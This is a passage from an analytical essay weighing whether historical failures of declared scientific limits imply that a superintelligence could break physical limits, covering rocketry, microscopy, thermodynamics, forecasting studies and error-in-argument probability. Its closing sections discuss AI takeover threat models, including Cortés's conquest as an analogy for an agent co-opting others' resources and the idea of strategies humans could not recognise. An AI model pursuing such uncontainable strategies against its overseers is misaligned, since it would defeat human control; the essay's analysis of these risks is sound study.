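e^(*v*/*u*)

kilograms. Suppose all of nitroglycerin's 1,500 calories per gram went into the motion of the exhaust. The exhaust would leave at about 3.5 kilometres a second, and the ratio would be e^(11.27/3.54) ≈ 24. Kerosene and liquid oxygen in a real engine manage about 3 kilometres a second, which gives a ratio of about 43. Tanks, engines, air resistance and the pull of gravity during the climb make the real figure much larger. The Soviet probe Luna 2 hit the Moon in 1959 with a payload of about half a ton, after its rocket had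 burnt several hundred tons of fuel.

Fabius Maximus notes that Bickerton was attacking a proposal to use a giant cannon. This hardly helps Bickerton's argument, because a cannon's charge stays behind, while a rocket carries its fuel at least part of the way.

The correct method was already in print. Wooster Physicists' *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes* recounts that the American rocket pioneer Robert Goddard had published a treatise in 1919 whose final section calculated the smallest mass that could raise one pound to an "infinite" altitude. Bickerton's argument was still circulating in 1935, when a newspaper column, *Random Notes*, repeated it with dynamite in place of nitroglycerin.

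In 1941 the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell used the right kind of equation, but calculated that a round trip to the Moon would take a million tons at launch for each pound of payload. Clarke gives the correct figure, with the technology of his day, as roughly one ton per pound. Because the equation is exponential, a much smaller error in the exponent was enough to make the result wrong by a factor of a million. One ton per pound is a ratio of about 2,240, or e^7.7, and a million tons per pound is e^21.5, so Campbell overestimated the exponent by a factor of only 2.8. He did so by choosing a wasteful path and an acceleration so gentle that the rocket burnt most of its fuel just holding itself up.

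### Finding another method

Newcomb also wrote in his 1901 essay that the nature of light limits the power of microscopes, and that no process whatever could reveal an individual molecule.

He was referring to a result that the German physicist Ernst Abbe published in 1873. Light spreads out as it passes through a lens, so a microscope turns every bright point into a small blurred disc. Two points blur into one if they are closer together than about

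*d* = λ / (2 *n* sin θ)

where λ is the wavelength of the light, *n* measures how strongly the medium in front of the lens bends light, and θ is half the angle of the cone of light that the lens collects. In the best ordinary lenses *n* sin θ reaches about 1.4. With green light of 550 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), *d* is then about 200 nanometres, which is larger than most viruses.

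Abbe's formula is still correct for the blur, but two overlapping discs are a problem only if both points shine at once. In 2006 Eric Betzig and his colleagues labelled a sample with molecules that they could switch on a few at a time. A lone molecule still makes a disc 200 nanometres wide, but they could locate the disc's centre much more precisely than that. If the spread of the blur is *s* and the camera collects *N* photons, the error in the centre is about *s*/√*N*. With *s* = 100 nanometres and 400 photons, the error is about 5 nanometres. After imaging one set of molecules, the microscope switches them off, switches on others, and builds up the picture over thousands of frames.

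Stefan Hell had found another way past the limit in the 1990s. He surrounded the illuminating spot with a ring of light that stops molecules from glowing, so only those at the centre still shine. The limit therefore did not apply to "any process whatever". Hell, Betzig and William Moerner, who had detected a single molecule with light in 1989, shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

Chipmakers, who use light to print circuits, met the same limit. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014), a survey by a chip designer, describes how lasers with a 193-nanometre wavelength should not have been able to print features smaller than 193/2.8 ≈ 69 nanometres, yet factories used them for the chip generations called 45, 22 and eventually 14 nanometres. Engineers distorted the stencil so that the blurred image came out in the right shape. Markov writes, "Clearly, some limits are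 formulated to be broken!" This slightly overstates the case, because Abbe's limit restricts how closely one exposure can space a row of lines, and the names of chip generations don't give that spacing. The finest wires on Intel's 22-nanometre chips repeated about every 80 nanometres. For closer spacing, manufacturers print several patterns in turn and interleave them, which avoids the limit much as Betzig's microscope does.

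Solar cells provide another conditional limit. In 1961 William Shockley and Hans-Joachim Queisser calculated the maximum efficiency of a cell made from one layer of semiconductor. Photons below a certain energy, called the band gap, pass through the semiconductor, and those above it lose their excess energy as heat. Silicon has a band gap of 1.1 electronvolts, so a blue photon of 2.8 electronvolts loses about 60% of its energy. Widening the gap reduces this heat loss but lets more photons pass through, and the best compromise converts about 33.7% of the energy in ordinary sunlight.

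The calculation assumes one layer, so engineers used several. The top layer has a wide gap and converts blue light efficiently, while the rest of the light passes through to layers with narrower gaps. These stacks have converted more than 47% of concentrated sunlight into electricity. Adding layers raises the efficiency limit but doesn't remove it. The Sun's surface is at about 5,800 kelvin and a cell on Earth is at about 300, and no device can convert heat flowing between those temperatures into work with an efficiency above 1 − 300/5,800, or about 95%.

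The theory often said to have proved graphene impossible is right for crystals of essentially infinite size but doesn't rule out small ones, as one contributor to *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* explains. Graphene is a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and in the 1930s Rudolf Peierls and Lev Landau argued that heat would shake a two-dimensional crystal out of order. In 2004 Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated graphene by peeling layers off graphite with adhesive tape. In the simplest version of the theory, the average squared displacement of an atom within the sheet grows only as the logarithm of the sheet's width in atoms. A sheet a thousandth of a millimetre wide is about 4,000 atoms across, and a sheet a metre wide about 4 billion. The natural logarithms of these numbers are 8.3 and 22, so making the sheet a million times wider increases the squared displacement less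 than threefold. The disorder would become infinite in a large enough sheet, but no real sample is anywhere near that size.

The theory also assumes a free, flat sheet. Real graphene ripples into the third dimension. Another contributor notes that a loose piece readily scrolls up, so people usually lay it on a backing or stretch it across a frame.

### Limits that held

In 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual-motion machines. It also stopped examining attempts to square the circle, trisect an angle or double a cube, the three problems that Newcomb later cited as proven impossibilities. Both were good decisions, even though physicists did not establish the conservation of energy until the 1840s. Inventors have kept trying to build perpetual-motion machines, but no machine has ever put out more energy than it took in.

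The law of conservation of energy once came under real suspicion. In the 1920s physicists found that electrons from one kind of radioactive decay came out with varying energies, usually less than the nucleus had lost. Niels Bohr was willing to believe that energy was conserved only on average. Wolfgang Pauli suggested in 1930 that an unseen particle, now called the neutrino, carried off the difference, and Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected it in 1956.

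The limit on heat engines is older than the law of energy. In 1824 a young French engineer, Sadi Carnot, asked how much work any engine could get from heat flowing between a hot body and a cold one. In modern terms, with temperatures on the absolute scale, the answer is at most

1 − *T*cold / *T*hot

of the heat taken in. The proof is worth following, because it doesn't mention pistons, steam or any other part of an engine. Take a hot body at 600 kelvin and a cold one at 300, so the limit is 50%. Suppose somebody invents an engine that reaches 60%. It takes 100 joules from the hot body, does 60 joules of work and releases 40 joules into the cold body. Now use that work to drive an ideal 50% engine in reverse, as a heat pump. With 60 joules of work, the pump takes 60 joules from the cold body and delivers 120 to the hot one. Overall the hot body has gained 20 joules and the cold body has lost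 20, with no work from outside. Heat would have flowed from cold to hot by itself, which nobody has ever seen happen.

Carnot believed that heat was a fluid that engines neither create nor destroy. Physicists abandoned that false theory within a few decades, but his limit survived with a corrected proof. Today's best gas-fired power stations convert about 64% of their fuel's energy into electricity. Their turbines run at around 1,900 kelvin, for which Carnot's formula allows about 84%. Carnot's limit applies only to heat engines, so a fuel cell, which turns chemical energy directly into electricity, can exceed the Carnot efficiency for its own operating temperature.

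The speed of light had its own scare. In September 2011 a team called OPERA reported that neutrinos sent from the CERN laboratory near Geneva had reached a detector in Italy, 730 kilometres away, about 60 nanoseconds too early. Light takes 2.4 milliseconds to cover that distance, so the neutrinos seemed to beat it by

60 × 10⁻⁹ / 2.4 × 10⁻³ ≈ 0.000025

or one part in 40,000. The team had checked the result for months and put the statistical odds against a fluke very high. There was already a reason for doubt, however. In 1987 astronomers saw a star explode about 168,000 light years away, and its neutrinos arrived about three hours before its light, which takes longer to get out of an exploding star. With OPERA's advantage they would have arrived about four years early. The comparison wasn't decisive, since OPERA's neutrinos had much more energy. In early 2012 the team found a badly connected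 optical cable that had thrown off the timing, along with a smaller fault in a clock. Another detector in the same Italian laboratory measured the neutrinos' speed and found no difference from that of light.

Claude Shannon's limit on communication is a mathematical theorem. In 1948 he proved that every noisy channel has a capacity, a rate in bits per second below which a sender can make errors as rare as desired and above which nobody can. For a channel of bandwidth *B*, with signal power *S* and random noise of power *N*, the capacity is

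*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

An old telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times stronger than the noise could therefore carry about 3,000 × 10 = 30,000 bits a second. Modems that appeared in the 1990s received 56,000 bits a second without breaking the rule, because the telephone network had changed. Much of it was digital by then, and internet companies connected to it directly, which removed one of the main sources of noise and gave the channel a higher capacity.

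Shannon's proof didn't show how to build a practical code that comes close to the limit, and for more than forty years the codes in use fell well short. In 1993 Claude Berrou and his colleagues in France presented one that came so close that other engineers at first suspected a mistake. By 2001 Sae-Young Chung and his colleagues had a code that, in simulations, came within 0.04 decibels of the limit, which means it needed only about 1% more signal power than the theoretical minimum. Nobody has gone past the limit, and mobile networks have grown faster mostly by adding antennas, frequencies and transmitters, which create more capacity.

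### Predicted ends of chip scaling

Forecasts about computer chips have been wrong in both directions. For decades the number of transistors that fit on a chip doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law, and experts repeatedly predicted that some obstacle would end it. Markov reviews a number of these obstacles. When the insulating layer inside a transistor became only a few atoms thick and began to leak current, designers raised the channel into a fin and wrapped the control electrode around it. When wires became a bottleneck, designers added more layers of wiring, going from four in 2000 to sixteen a decade or so later.

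Other expectations were too hopeful. The industry's roadmap once predicted processors running at 10 gigahertz for the 45-nanometre generation, but the actual chips ran at 3 to 4. The reason lies in a rule called Dennard scaling. The power that a transistor uses is proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × frequency

If every dimension of a chip's transistors and their voltage shrink by a factor of *k*, the chip can run *k* times faster without getting hotter. Capacitance falls by a factor of *k* and squared voltage by *k*², while frequency rises by *k*, so each transistor uses 1/*k*² as much power, and *k*² times as many fit in the same area. But transistors leak current and make errors below a certain voltage, and around 2004 the voltage stopped falling in proportion to their size. Without the saving from lower voltage, each shrink with the same increase in speed multiplies the heat from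 every square millimetre by *k*². Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor that year because it would have been so hard to cool.

In 2014 Markov reported an industry consensus that Moore's law would last another ten to twenty years. Calculations from basic physics allowed for 150 or even 600 years, but he thought these limits were too loose to be useful to engineers. He also cited a forecast that heat would soon require 99% of a chip to be switched off at any moment.

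Twelve years later, Moore's law has slowed but not stopped. Apple's main phone chip had about 2 billion transistors on 89 square millimetres in 2014 and about 19 billion on 104 in 2023, an eightfold rise in density, or a doubling every three years. Factories now print with light of 13.5 nanometres, a technology whose light sources were still too weak when Markov wrote. In late 2025 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began volume production of a generation it calls 2 nanometres. Memory cells, though, have hardly shrunk in recent generations. Neither the 10-gigahertz chip nor the 99% dark chip has arrived. The fastest desktop processors reach about 6 gigahertz, and manufacturers avoided the dark chip by letting power rise, to 700 watts for the Nvidia H100 processor of 2022, and by devoting much of the chip's area to specialised circuits that do more work per joule.

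### The cases sorted

A few of these cases could fit under more than one heading. Newcomb's claim depended on an assumption about wings as well as on the materials of 1901. Kelvin's depended on an assumption about nature, not about a device, that there was no unknown energy source. Shannon's limit comes from a theorem, but it belongs with the physical limits because no agent can exceed it once the channel is fixed.

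| Case | What people claimed | Kind of limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comte, 1835 | Nobody will learn what stars contain | Engineering (methods and knowledge) | Fell in 1859 for the Sun; exact amounts took a century |
| Newcomb, 1901–03 | No known materials and machines will carry people far by air | Engineering | Fell in 1903 |
| Pickering, after 1903 | Aeroplanes cannot race trains or cars | Engineering (engine power) | Fell; the cube law stands |
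| Rutherford, 1933 | Atomic energy is moonshine with present means | Engineering | Fell in 1942, by a different method |
| Fermi, 1939 | Ten per cent chance of a chain reaction | Engineering (knowledge); a probability, not a ban | The chain reaction worked |
| Industry roadmap, 2014 | Moore's law has 10 to 20 years left | Engineering | Still open; density grows more slowly |
| Chip voltage, about 2004 | Voltage cannot keep falling as transistors shrink | Engineering | Largely held; clock speeds levelled off |
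| Dark silicon, by 2014 | Heat will keep 99% of a chip switched off | Engineering | Has not happened |
| Kelvin, 1862 onwards | The Sun is at most tens or hundreds of millions of years old | Conditional (no unknown energy source) | Fell with the discovery of fusion |
| Bickerton, 1926 | No explosive can send anything to the Moon | Conditional (the fuel must go too) | Fell; the assumption was false |
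| Campbell, 1941 | A Moon trip takes a million tons per pound | Conditional (wasteful path, low acceleration) | Fell; the assumptions were unnecessary |
| Abbe, 1873 | Light cannot separate points closer than about 200 nanometres | Conditional (all points shine at once) | Avoided; the blur remains |
| Shockley and Queisser, 1961 | A solar cell converts at most about a third of sunlight | Conditional (one layer) | Avoided by stacking layers |
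| Peierls and Landau, 1930s | Two-dimensional crystals cannot exist | Conditional (unlimited size; free, flat sheet) | Avoided in small, rippled or supported sheets |
| Perpetual motion | No machine puts out more energy than it takes in | Physical | Held |
| Carnot, 1824 | No heat engine exceeds 1 − *T*cold/*T*hot | Physical | Held, though Carnot's theory of heat did not |
| Speed of light | No signal travels faster | Physical | Held; OPERA's result came from faulty equipment |
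| Shannon, 1948 | No code sends reliably above capacity | Physical, for a given channel | Held; codes come within about 1% in power |

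## What the record of failed limits supports

The argument from failed limits treats the mistakes of people like Newcomb and Rutherford as evidence about the limits that experts declare today. Its steps are:

1. Experts have often declared that some feat is impossible.
2. Many of those declarations turned out to be false.
3. The limits that experts now declare for a superintelligence are declarations of the same kind.
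4. So nobody should trust the limits declared for a superintelligence.

"Trust" in the last step is ambiguous, so a reader could conclude that a declared limit is probably false, or only that it could be false. AISafety.info makes only the weaker claim, that a superintelligence "might" do things we now think impossible. The stronger claim depends on what proportion of declared limits have turned out to be false, but the only quantity in step 2 is "many".

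### Which verdicts people retell

Failed limits make better stories than correct ones. The eminent astronomer Simon Newcomb is remembered for dismissing flying machines eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew. Few people quote his correct rejection of a plan to produce rain with dynamite.

An invented example shows how much this selection effect can distort the record. Suppose experts declare 100 limits, of which 20 turn out to be wrong and 80 hold. People retell half of the wrong ones but only one in twenty of those that hold.

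| | Declared | Share retold | Number retold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell | 20 | 1 in 2 | 10 |
| Held | 80 | 1 in 20 | 4 |
| All | 100 | | 14 |

Somebody who knows only the fourteen famous cases sees 10/14, or 71%, failures. The real rate is 20%.

The real odds of failure here are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Retelling multiplies them by the ratio of the two retelling rates, which is ten in this case, so the remembered odds are 2.5, a failure rate of 71%. To work back from the famous cases to the real rate, we would need to know this ratio, and nobody has measured it for declared limits. A remembered rate of 71% would be accurate if people retold failures and successes equally often, but if they retold failures fifty times as often, the real rate would be just under 5%.

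One contributor to *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* recommends reading old journals, which are full of reports of amazing breakthroughs that came to nothing. A scientist who dismissed all such reports would almost always have been right, but the correct dismissals would not have been memorable enough to quote.

People on the other side also choose their examples selectively. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) found that most arguments about long-range forecasting were purely anecdotal. Writers listed a few forecasts that now look prescient to argue that it was feasible, or a few that failed badly to argue that it was hopeless.

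Counting the limits that have held also makes limits look sounder than they are, because the count includes some that are false but not yet refuted. In 1850, it would have included Comte's claim about the stars, which nobody refuted until 1859. This bias matters less for the impossibility of perpetual motion, which inventors have tried to overcome for centuries, than for a limit that somebody declared last year and nobody has tried to break.

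### Which claims count

Even a complete list would not settle the matter, because the failure rate depends on which limits are counted. A physicist's remark to a journalist, an industry's ten-year forecast and a consequence of the second law of thermodynamics are all "declared limits", but they rest on very different evidence.

Suppose the 100 limits in the invented example consist of 50 confident remarks, 40 engineering forecasts and 10 consequences of well-tested law. If 14 of the remarks, 6 of the forecasts and none of the consequences fail, the failure rates are 28%, 15% and zero. The overall rate of 20% is wrong for all three classes, and applying it to the speed of light would be especially misleading.

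Many proposed limits on a superintelligence are derived from tested physical laws. The AI Impacts argument about chaotic systems is one example. It may contain a mistake, but the failure of old newspaper predictions about aeroplanes is poor evidence that it does.

A record with no failures is weaker evidence when it covers only a few limits. If one in five limits that follow from tested laws were false, a sample of ten would still contain no failures about 11% of the time, since 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11. Carnot's and Shannon's limits are famous partly because they held, so famous examples like these can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

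Classifying the cases with hindsight can also bias the count. By 1890 chemists had excellent evidence that no process turns one element into another, and most would have called this a law of nature. In the first years of the twentieth century, Rutherford and Frederick Soddy found that thorium was turning into other elements by itself. The chemists had tested only chemical processes, so we could now reclassify their limit as conditional. But if we did this for every physical limit that failed, physical limits would have a perfect record by definition. A fair count has to classify each claim by the evidence available when people made it. Tested laws then have at least one failure, though it occurred outside the conditions in which anybody had tested the law.

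### From some limits to a particular one

If historians established that a fifth of all declared limits turn out to be wrong, one in five would be a sensible starting estimate for a limit we knew nothing else about. But anyone who can read the reasoning behind a particular limit has better evidence than the average for all limits. If we relied on the average alone, we would have to give the next perpetual-motion machine a one-in-five chance of working.

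It also matters whether we ask about some limit or a particular one. Suppose there are ten independent limits, each with a 1% chance of being false. The chance that at least one of them is false is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

So it may be reasonable to expect that some limit will fail while doubting that any particular one will. A plan that needs one specific limit to fail still has only a 1% chance, and a plan that needs three to fail has a chance of 0.01³, or one in a million. An agent that can use whichever limit fails has a much better chance, but it needs a plan for each possible failure, and some failures would be of no use to anyone.

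### Yudkowsky's search for justified pessimism

In the 2013 post that began the discussion in *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*, Yudkowsky asked readers for cases where scientists were wrongly pessimistic, but where the optimists would have had the weaker case if both sides had argued carefully with only the knowledge of their time. He preferred claims about technology and suggested leaving out any technology that took more than about seventy years to arrive.

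He had only two examples, which he called "sort of two". Fermi's estimate of a ten per cent chance of a chain reaction wasn't a claim that it was impossible, and Kelvin's estimate of the Sun's age wasn't about technology.

Most of the cases that commenters added also miss his conditions, and several were about nature. Geologists resisted continental drift partly because nobody had a workable mechanism for moving continents. Astronomers once rejected a moving Earth because it should make the stars appear to shift over the year, and they saw no shift. Their reasoning was good, but it assumed that the stars were not enormously far away. Even the nearest star shifts by only about 1.5 seconds of arc in six months, and the best observers before the telescope could measure to about 60 seconds of arc, so they would have needed instruments forty times as precise. Copernicus published in 1543, and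 the first reliable measurement of the shift came in 1838, so this pessimism also lasted too long to meet the seventy-year condition.

The graphene example comes closest to what Yudkowsky wanted, since it concerns something people can make. But one commenter thought the pessimists could have avoided even this error by remembering that a sheet can lie on a backing.

Another suggested example works against the argument from failed limits, because in it an eminent scientist was wrong to reject a limit. In the 1930s the young Indian physicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar calculated that a white dwarf, the dense remnant of a dead star, cannot support itself above about 1.4 times the Sun's mass. Arthur Eddington, the most famous astrophysicist in Britain, thought the consequence absurd and hoped that some further law of nature would prevent it. As the commenter notes, Eddington was counting on new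 physics, while the mathematics supported Chandrasekhar, whose limit still stands.

A commenter in the discussion also listed old dismissals of artificial intelligence, including a 1960 claim by Mortimer Taube, a pioneer of document indexing, that machines could not play chess. Another commenter checked the context and found that Taube had never denied that a machine could choose good moves. He meant that playing chess involves something like the human experience of seeing the board. He may well have been wrong about this, but a chess program's victories don't refute him. The short version of his claim left out this context, much as the newspapers dropped Rutherford's qualification, and made a philosophical opinion look like a failed prediction.

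If justified mistakes are as rare as this search suggests, a careful contemporary could have found the flaw in the reasoning behind most of the famous failures. Bickerton's error about the Moon rocket, for example, could have been caught because Goddard's treatise was already in print. This is a reason to trust limits whose reasoning has survived determined attempts to find a flaw. But an appeal to the readers of one forum is weak evidence, and it is hard to judge in hindsight what people should have known. The commenter who recommended old journals thought Yudkowsky's standard too strict. Since most promised breakthroughs fail for reasons nobody foresees, pessimism may often have been reasonable even when the argument for it was poor.

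Bickerton thought his calculation was sound, and a physicist who makes a similar mistake about superintelligence today would feel just as sure.

### What scored forecasts measure

Several researchers have checked large collections of technology forecasts, which avoids choosing cases by their fame. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so, and experts in the relevant field did no better than other people. Predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change, which is evidence against the idea that forecasters are much too ready to deny progress. This finding may not extend to claims that something is impossible, which are stronger than predictions of no change.

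In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?" Muehlhauser (2017) reports that the panel judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate, far fewer than the 90 to 95% that Kahn and Wiener had apparently expected. The panel rated the forecasts of business computers and satellite broadcasting highly. The forecasts of months-long human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

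Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a much better record. They extracted 81 forecasts for 2020 from publications of the 1990s, including a novel, and asked senior US Army scientists to score each from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, networks and other information technology averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Albright's panel found a similar gap, with about 80% accuracy for computing and communications and less than 50% in other fields. Estimates of how accurate technology forecasts are therefore depend heavily on which forecasts are counted.

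In scoring the forecasts, Kott and Perconti turned every "might be possible, if research goes well" into "will be available", which makes the forecasters sound surer than they were. They also counted a technology as available if it existed in a tested or experimental form, a more generous standard than widespread use.

Forecasts did worse on a stricter test in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which checked when events happened as well as whether they did. According to Kott and Perconti, a forecast passed if its date was wrong by no more than 30% of the time it looked ahead, so a twenty-year forecast could be off by six years either way. About 38% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead passed, and 14% of longer ones. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too early as too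 late.

The programmer Dan Luu scored the predictions of well-known futurists, using a Wikipedia list to avoid choosing them himself. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions are often said to be 86% accurate, scored 7%, mostly because he had expected exponential growth almost everywhere. Luu then compared the futurists with people who had good records, but he picked those people from memory and acknowledges that this may have biased the comparison. Holden Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes, rates the writers it examines more favorably, including Clarke and Isaac Asimov, and concludes that they weren't guessing blindly. It also acknowledges that there is no clear standard for a good record.

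The argument from failed limits needs cases where forecasters expected too little, but almost all of these forecasts claimed that something would happen, so the ones that failed show forecasters expecting too much. One 1981 study, which Kott and Perconti describe, did include negative forecasts. Forecasters expected half of its eighteen scenarios for mental health care to occur and half not to. Thirteen of the eighteen predictions were right, but eighteen scenarios from one field are too few to give a useful rate. Kott and Perconti's own list of 81 forecasts includes four that something will not be available, such as battery-driven battlefield vehicles, or that networks will lack the capacity for it, but none of the four cites a law of nature as the obstacle.

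We also learn little from the studies about inventions that nobody foresaw, which Kott and Perconti call a profound limitation of their work and of the field. This gap matters because Clarke's failures of imagination would show up there. So the scored forecasts undermine the idea that experts always underestimate technology, but they don't show how often something declared impossible turns out to be possible.

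Muehlhauser reviewed much of this evidence and drew an even more cautious conclusion. Forecasters had often been vague, had seldom given probabilities, and had rarely been compared with a simple method such as extending the current trend. Without that comparison, a high score may mean only that the questions were easy.

### When the reasoning itself is wrong

Defenders of the argument from failed limits can reply that they only meant to warn against overconfidence. Experts who say "impossible" are sometimes wrong, so no declared limit is certain. This is true, but it is much weaker than the conclusion many readers draw from the Wright brothers' success. It applies equally to a limit with a 50% chance of being false and to one with a one-in-a-billion chance.

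They can also point out that even a limit derived from excellent physics passes through human hands, and that people make mistakes in calculations. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this into a formula. They were writing about the risk of a global catastrophe, but it applies equally to a claim that something is impossible. Let X be the event that an argument rules out or calls very unlikely, and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then

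P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

An expert's report gives P(X | A), the chance of the event X given that the argument is sound (A). We want P(X), the overall chance of the event, so we also have to consider the case where the argument is flawed.

Ord and colleagues take a report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the disaster still has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. Then

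P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

This is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Even if the reported probability of disaster had been zero, the answer would still be one in a million.

The assumed flaw rate isn't unreasonably high. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every paper got the scrutiny that papers in top journals get. A paper can also contain a serious mistake without being retracted.

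The same reasoning casts doubt on extremely small probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a particle collider would create a disastrous black hole. Suppose only one flawed safety argument in a billion would conceal a real disaster. For the overall chance to be below 10⁻⁴⁰, the chance of a flaw would then have to be below 10⁻³¹, and nobody's reasoning is that reliable.

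Ord and colleagues distinguish three places where an argument can go wrong. The theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the Earth's age from its loss of heat without knowing about radioactivity. The model, which applies the theory to a particular case, may leave something out. In 1954 the designers of the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of the lithium-7 in its fuel. Or someone may miscalculate. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

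If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation, the chance that all three are in order is

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

If the theory, the model and the calculation have invented probabilities of 0.9999, 0.98 and 0.999 of being correct, then P(A), the probability that the argument is sound, is about 0.979. Almost all of the roughly 2% chance of a flaw comes from the model. This fits the history of conditional limits, where the mistake was usually in the model, as it was in Bickerton's case.

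Long arguments are especially likely to contain errors. An influential analysis of whether a collider at Brookhaven in the United States might turn the Earth into "strange matter" put the risk below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about thirty steps in the analysis. Even if each step had only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, there would be about a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere in the argument. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap. The safety case relied on the fact that natural collisions had never destroyed the Earth, but this evidence is subject to an extreme selection effect, because nobody would be alive to report it if they had.

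Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument, and its reassuring conclusion survived. Their new bound on the risk was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the old one. The case illustrates why P(X | not A) matters so much. A flaw in a proof that something is impossible doesn't make it possible. It may be impossible for some other reason, or possible in principle but beyond anyone's means. Ord and colleagues consider P(X | not A) the hardest term to estimate, and defenders of the argument from failed limits tend to ignore it.

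Independent arguments reduce the doubt. If two arguments for the same limit each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Mangano and his colleague Steven Giddings made their case about black holes in layers. They argued that any black holes from the collider would quickly evaporate. If that was wrong, the black holes should at least keep their electric charge. If that was wrong too, black holes dangerous to the Earth would already have destroyed dense stars that we can still see. Combining arguments that rely on the same theory helps much less, because a fault in the theory would undermine them all. Experiments that test relativity in different ways add support for a maximum speed, but a hundred derivations that all assume relativity don't count as a hundred independent reasons to believe in one.

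We can use the formula to estimate roughly how much to worry about a superintelligence breaking a physical limit. Suppose a limit is the only protection against a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people alive, and there is a one in a million chance that the limit fails and a system exploits the failure. That is an expected 8,000 deaths, which deserves some attention. But if the same system also has a 1% chance of causing such a catastrophe by methods that known physics allows, that danger is 10,000 times as large, and a sensible defender would spend most of their effort on it. By contrast, relying on an engineering limit would be reckless if there is a 30% chance that the reasoning behind it is flawed or that somebody finds a better method.

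Ord and colleagues note that doubt about reasoning also lowers very high probabilities. If someone argues that a superintelligence is 99.9999% certain to overcome some obstacle, allowing for a flaw in the argument lowers that figure. Anyone who cites human fallibility against every proposed limit also has to apply it to confident claims about what a superintelligence could do.

The historical record is useful as evidence about P(not A). If we knew how often careful arguments from tested law had failed, we could put that rate into the formula. But to find the rate we would need a complete list of such arguments, sorted by the evidence available at the time, and the famous failures can't provide one.

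### How far away the ceiling is

The weakness of the argument from failed limits is no evidence that humans are near the physical limits, because a limit can be real and still be far away. The speed of light has survived every test as a limit, and at about 300,000 kilometres a second it is about 27,000 times the speed astronauts have reached returning from the Moon, which is about 11 kilometres a second.

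The better evidence that physical limits are far off doesn't depend on past mistakes about limits. AISafety.info argues that people have probably not come close to the limits of technology, since it seems possible to build machines much smaller and much larger than any so far. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies compares transistors with neurons, using only hardware that already exists. Both points are compatible with the known laws of nature. Other technologies have little room to improve. At the turbine temperatures of today's best gas-fired power stations, a perfect heat engine would produce only about a third more electricity than they already do.

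## Comparing humans with a much more intelligent agent

Another argument for expecting surprises from a superintelligence starts from animals instead of past forecasts. No ape could have foreseen that a related species would build dams, vaccines and helicopters. The argument continues:

1. Humans have done things that no ape could have foreseen, or understood on seeing them.
2. A superintelligence would be to humans as humans are to apes.
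3. So it would do things that no human can foresee, or would understand on seeing them.
4. So nobody should assume a ceiling on what it could do.

Many people who make the comparison stop at step 3, but the open-ceiling view needs step 4.

Humans are far more capable than chimpanzees, and chimpanzees' survival depends on what people decide about forests and hunting. At most about 300,000 chimpanzees live in the wild. But humans differ from chimpanzees in many ways at once. Human brains are about three times as large, and humans have language and learn from each other far more. It is hard to tell from the outcome which of these differences mattered.

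Yudkowsky and Soares use the Spanish conquest of the Americas as an example of a small advantage that proved decisive, in a case where both sides had human brains. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses, and by August 1521 he had taken the capital of an empire of several million people. But better weapons and planning don't fully explain his victory. Smallpox killed a large part of the capital's population in 1520, and most of the army that captured the city were local enemies of the Aztecs whom Cortés had recruited after he arrived. His recruitment of them suggests that an agent that starts with few resources may be able to use other people's.

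### Cognitive uncontainability

A third version compares earlier and later societies. In *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), an entry on the website Arbital, Yudkowsky imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to people in the eleventh century who want to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run cool river water over the surfaces of a room, but they wouldn't recognise the sketch as a solution because they don't know the facts that explain why it works.

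In his terms, an agent is cognitively uncontainable if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds or predict precisely what it can and can't do. It is strongly uncontainable if it can also win by using facts we don't know, so that we wouldn't recognise a winning strategy even if we saw it in advance.

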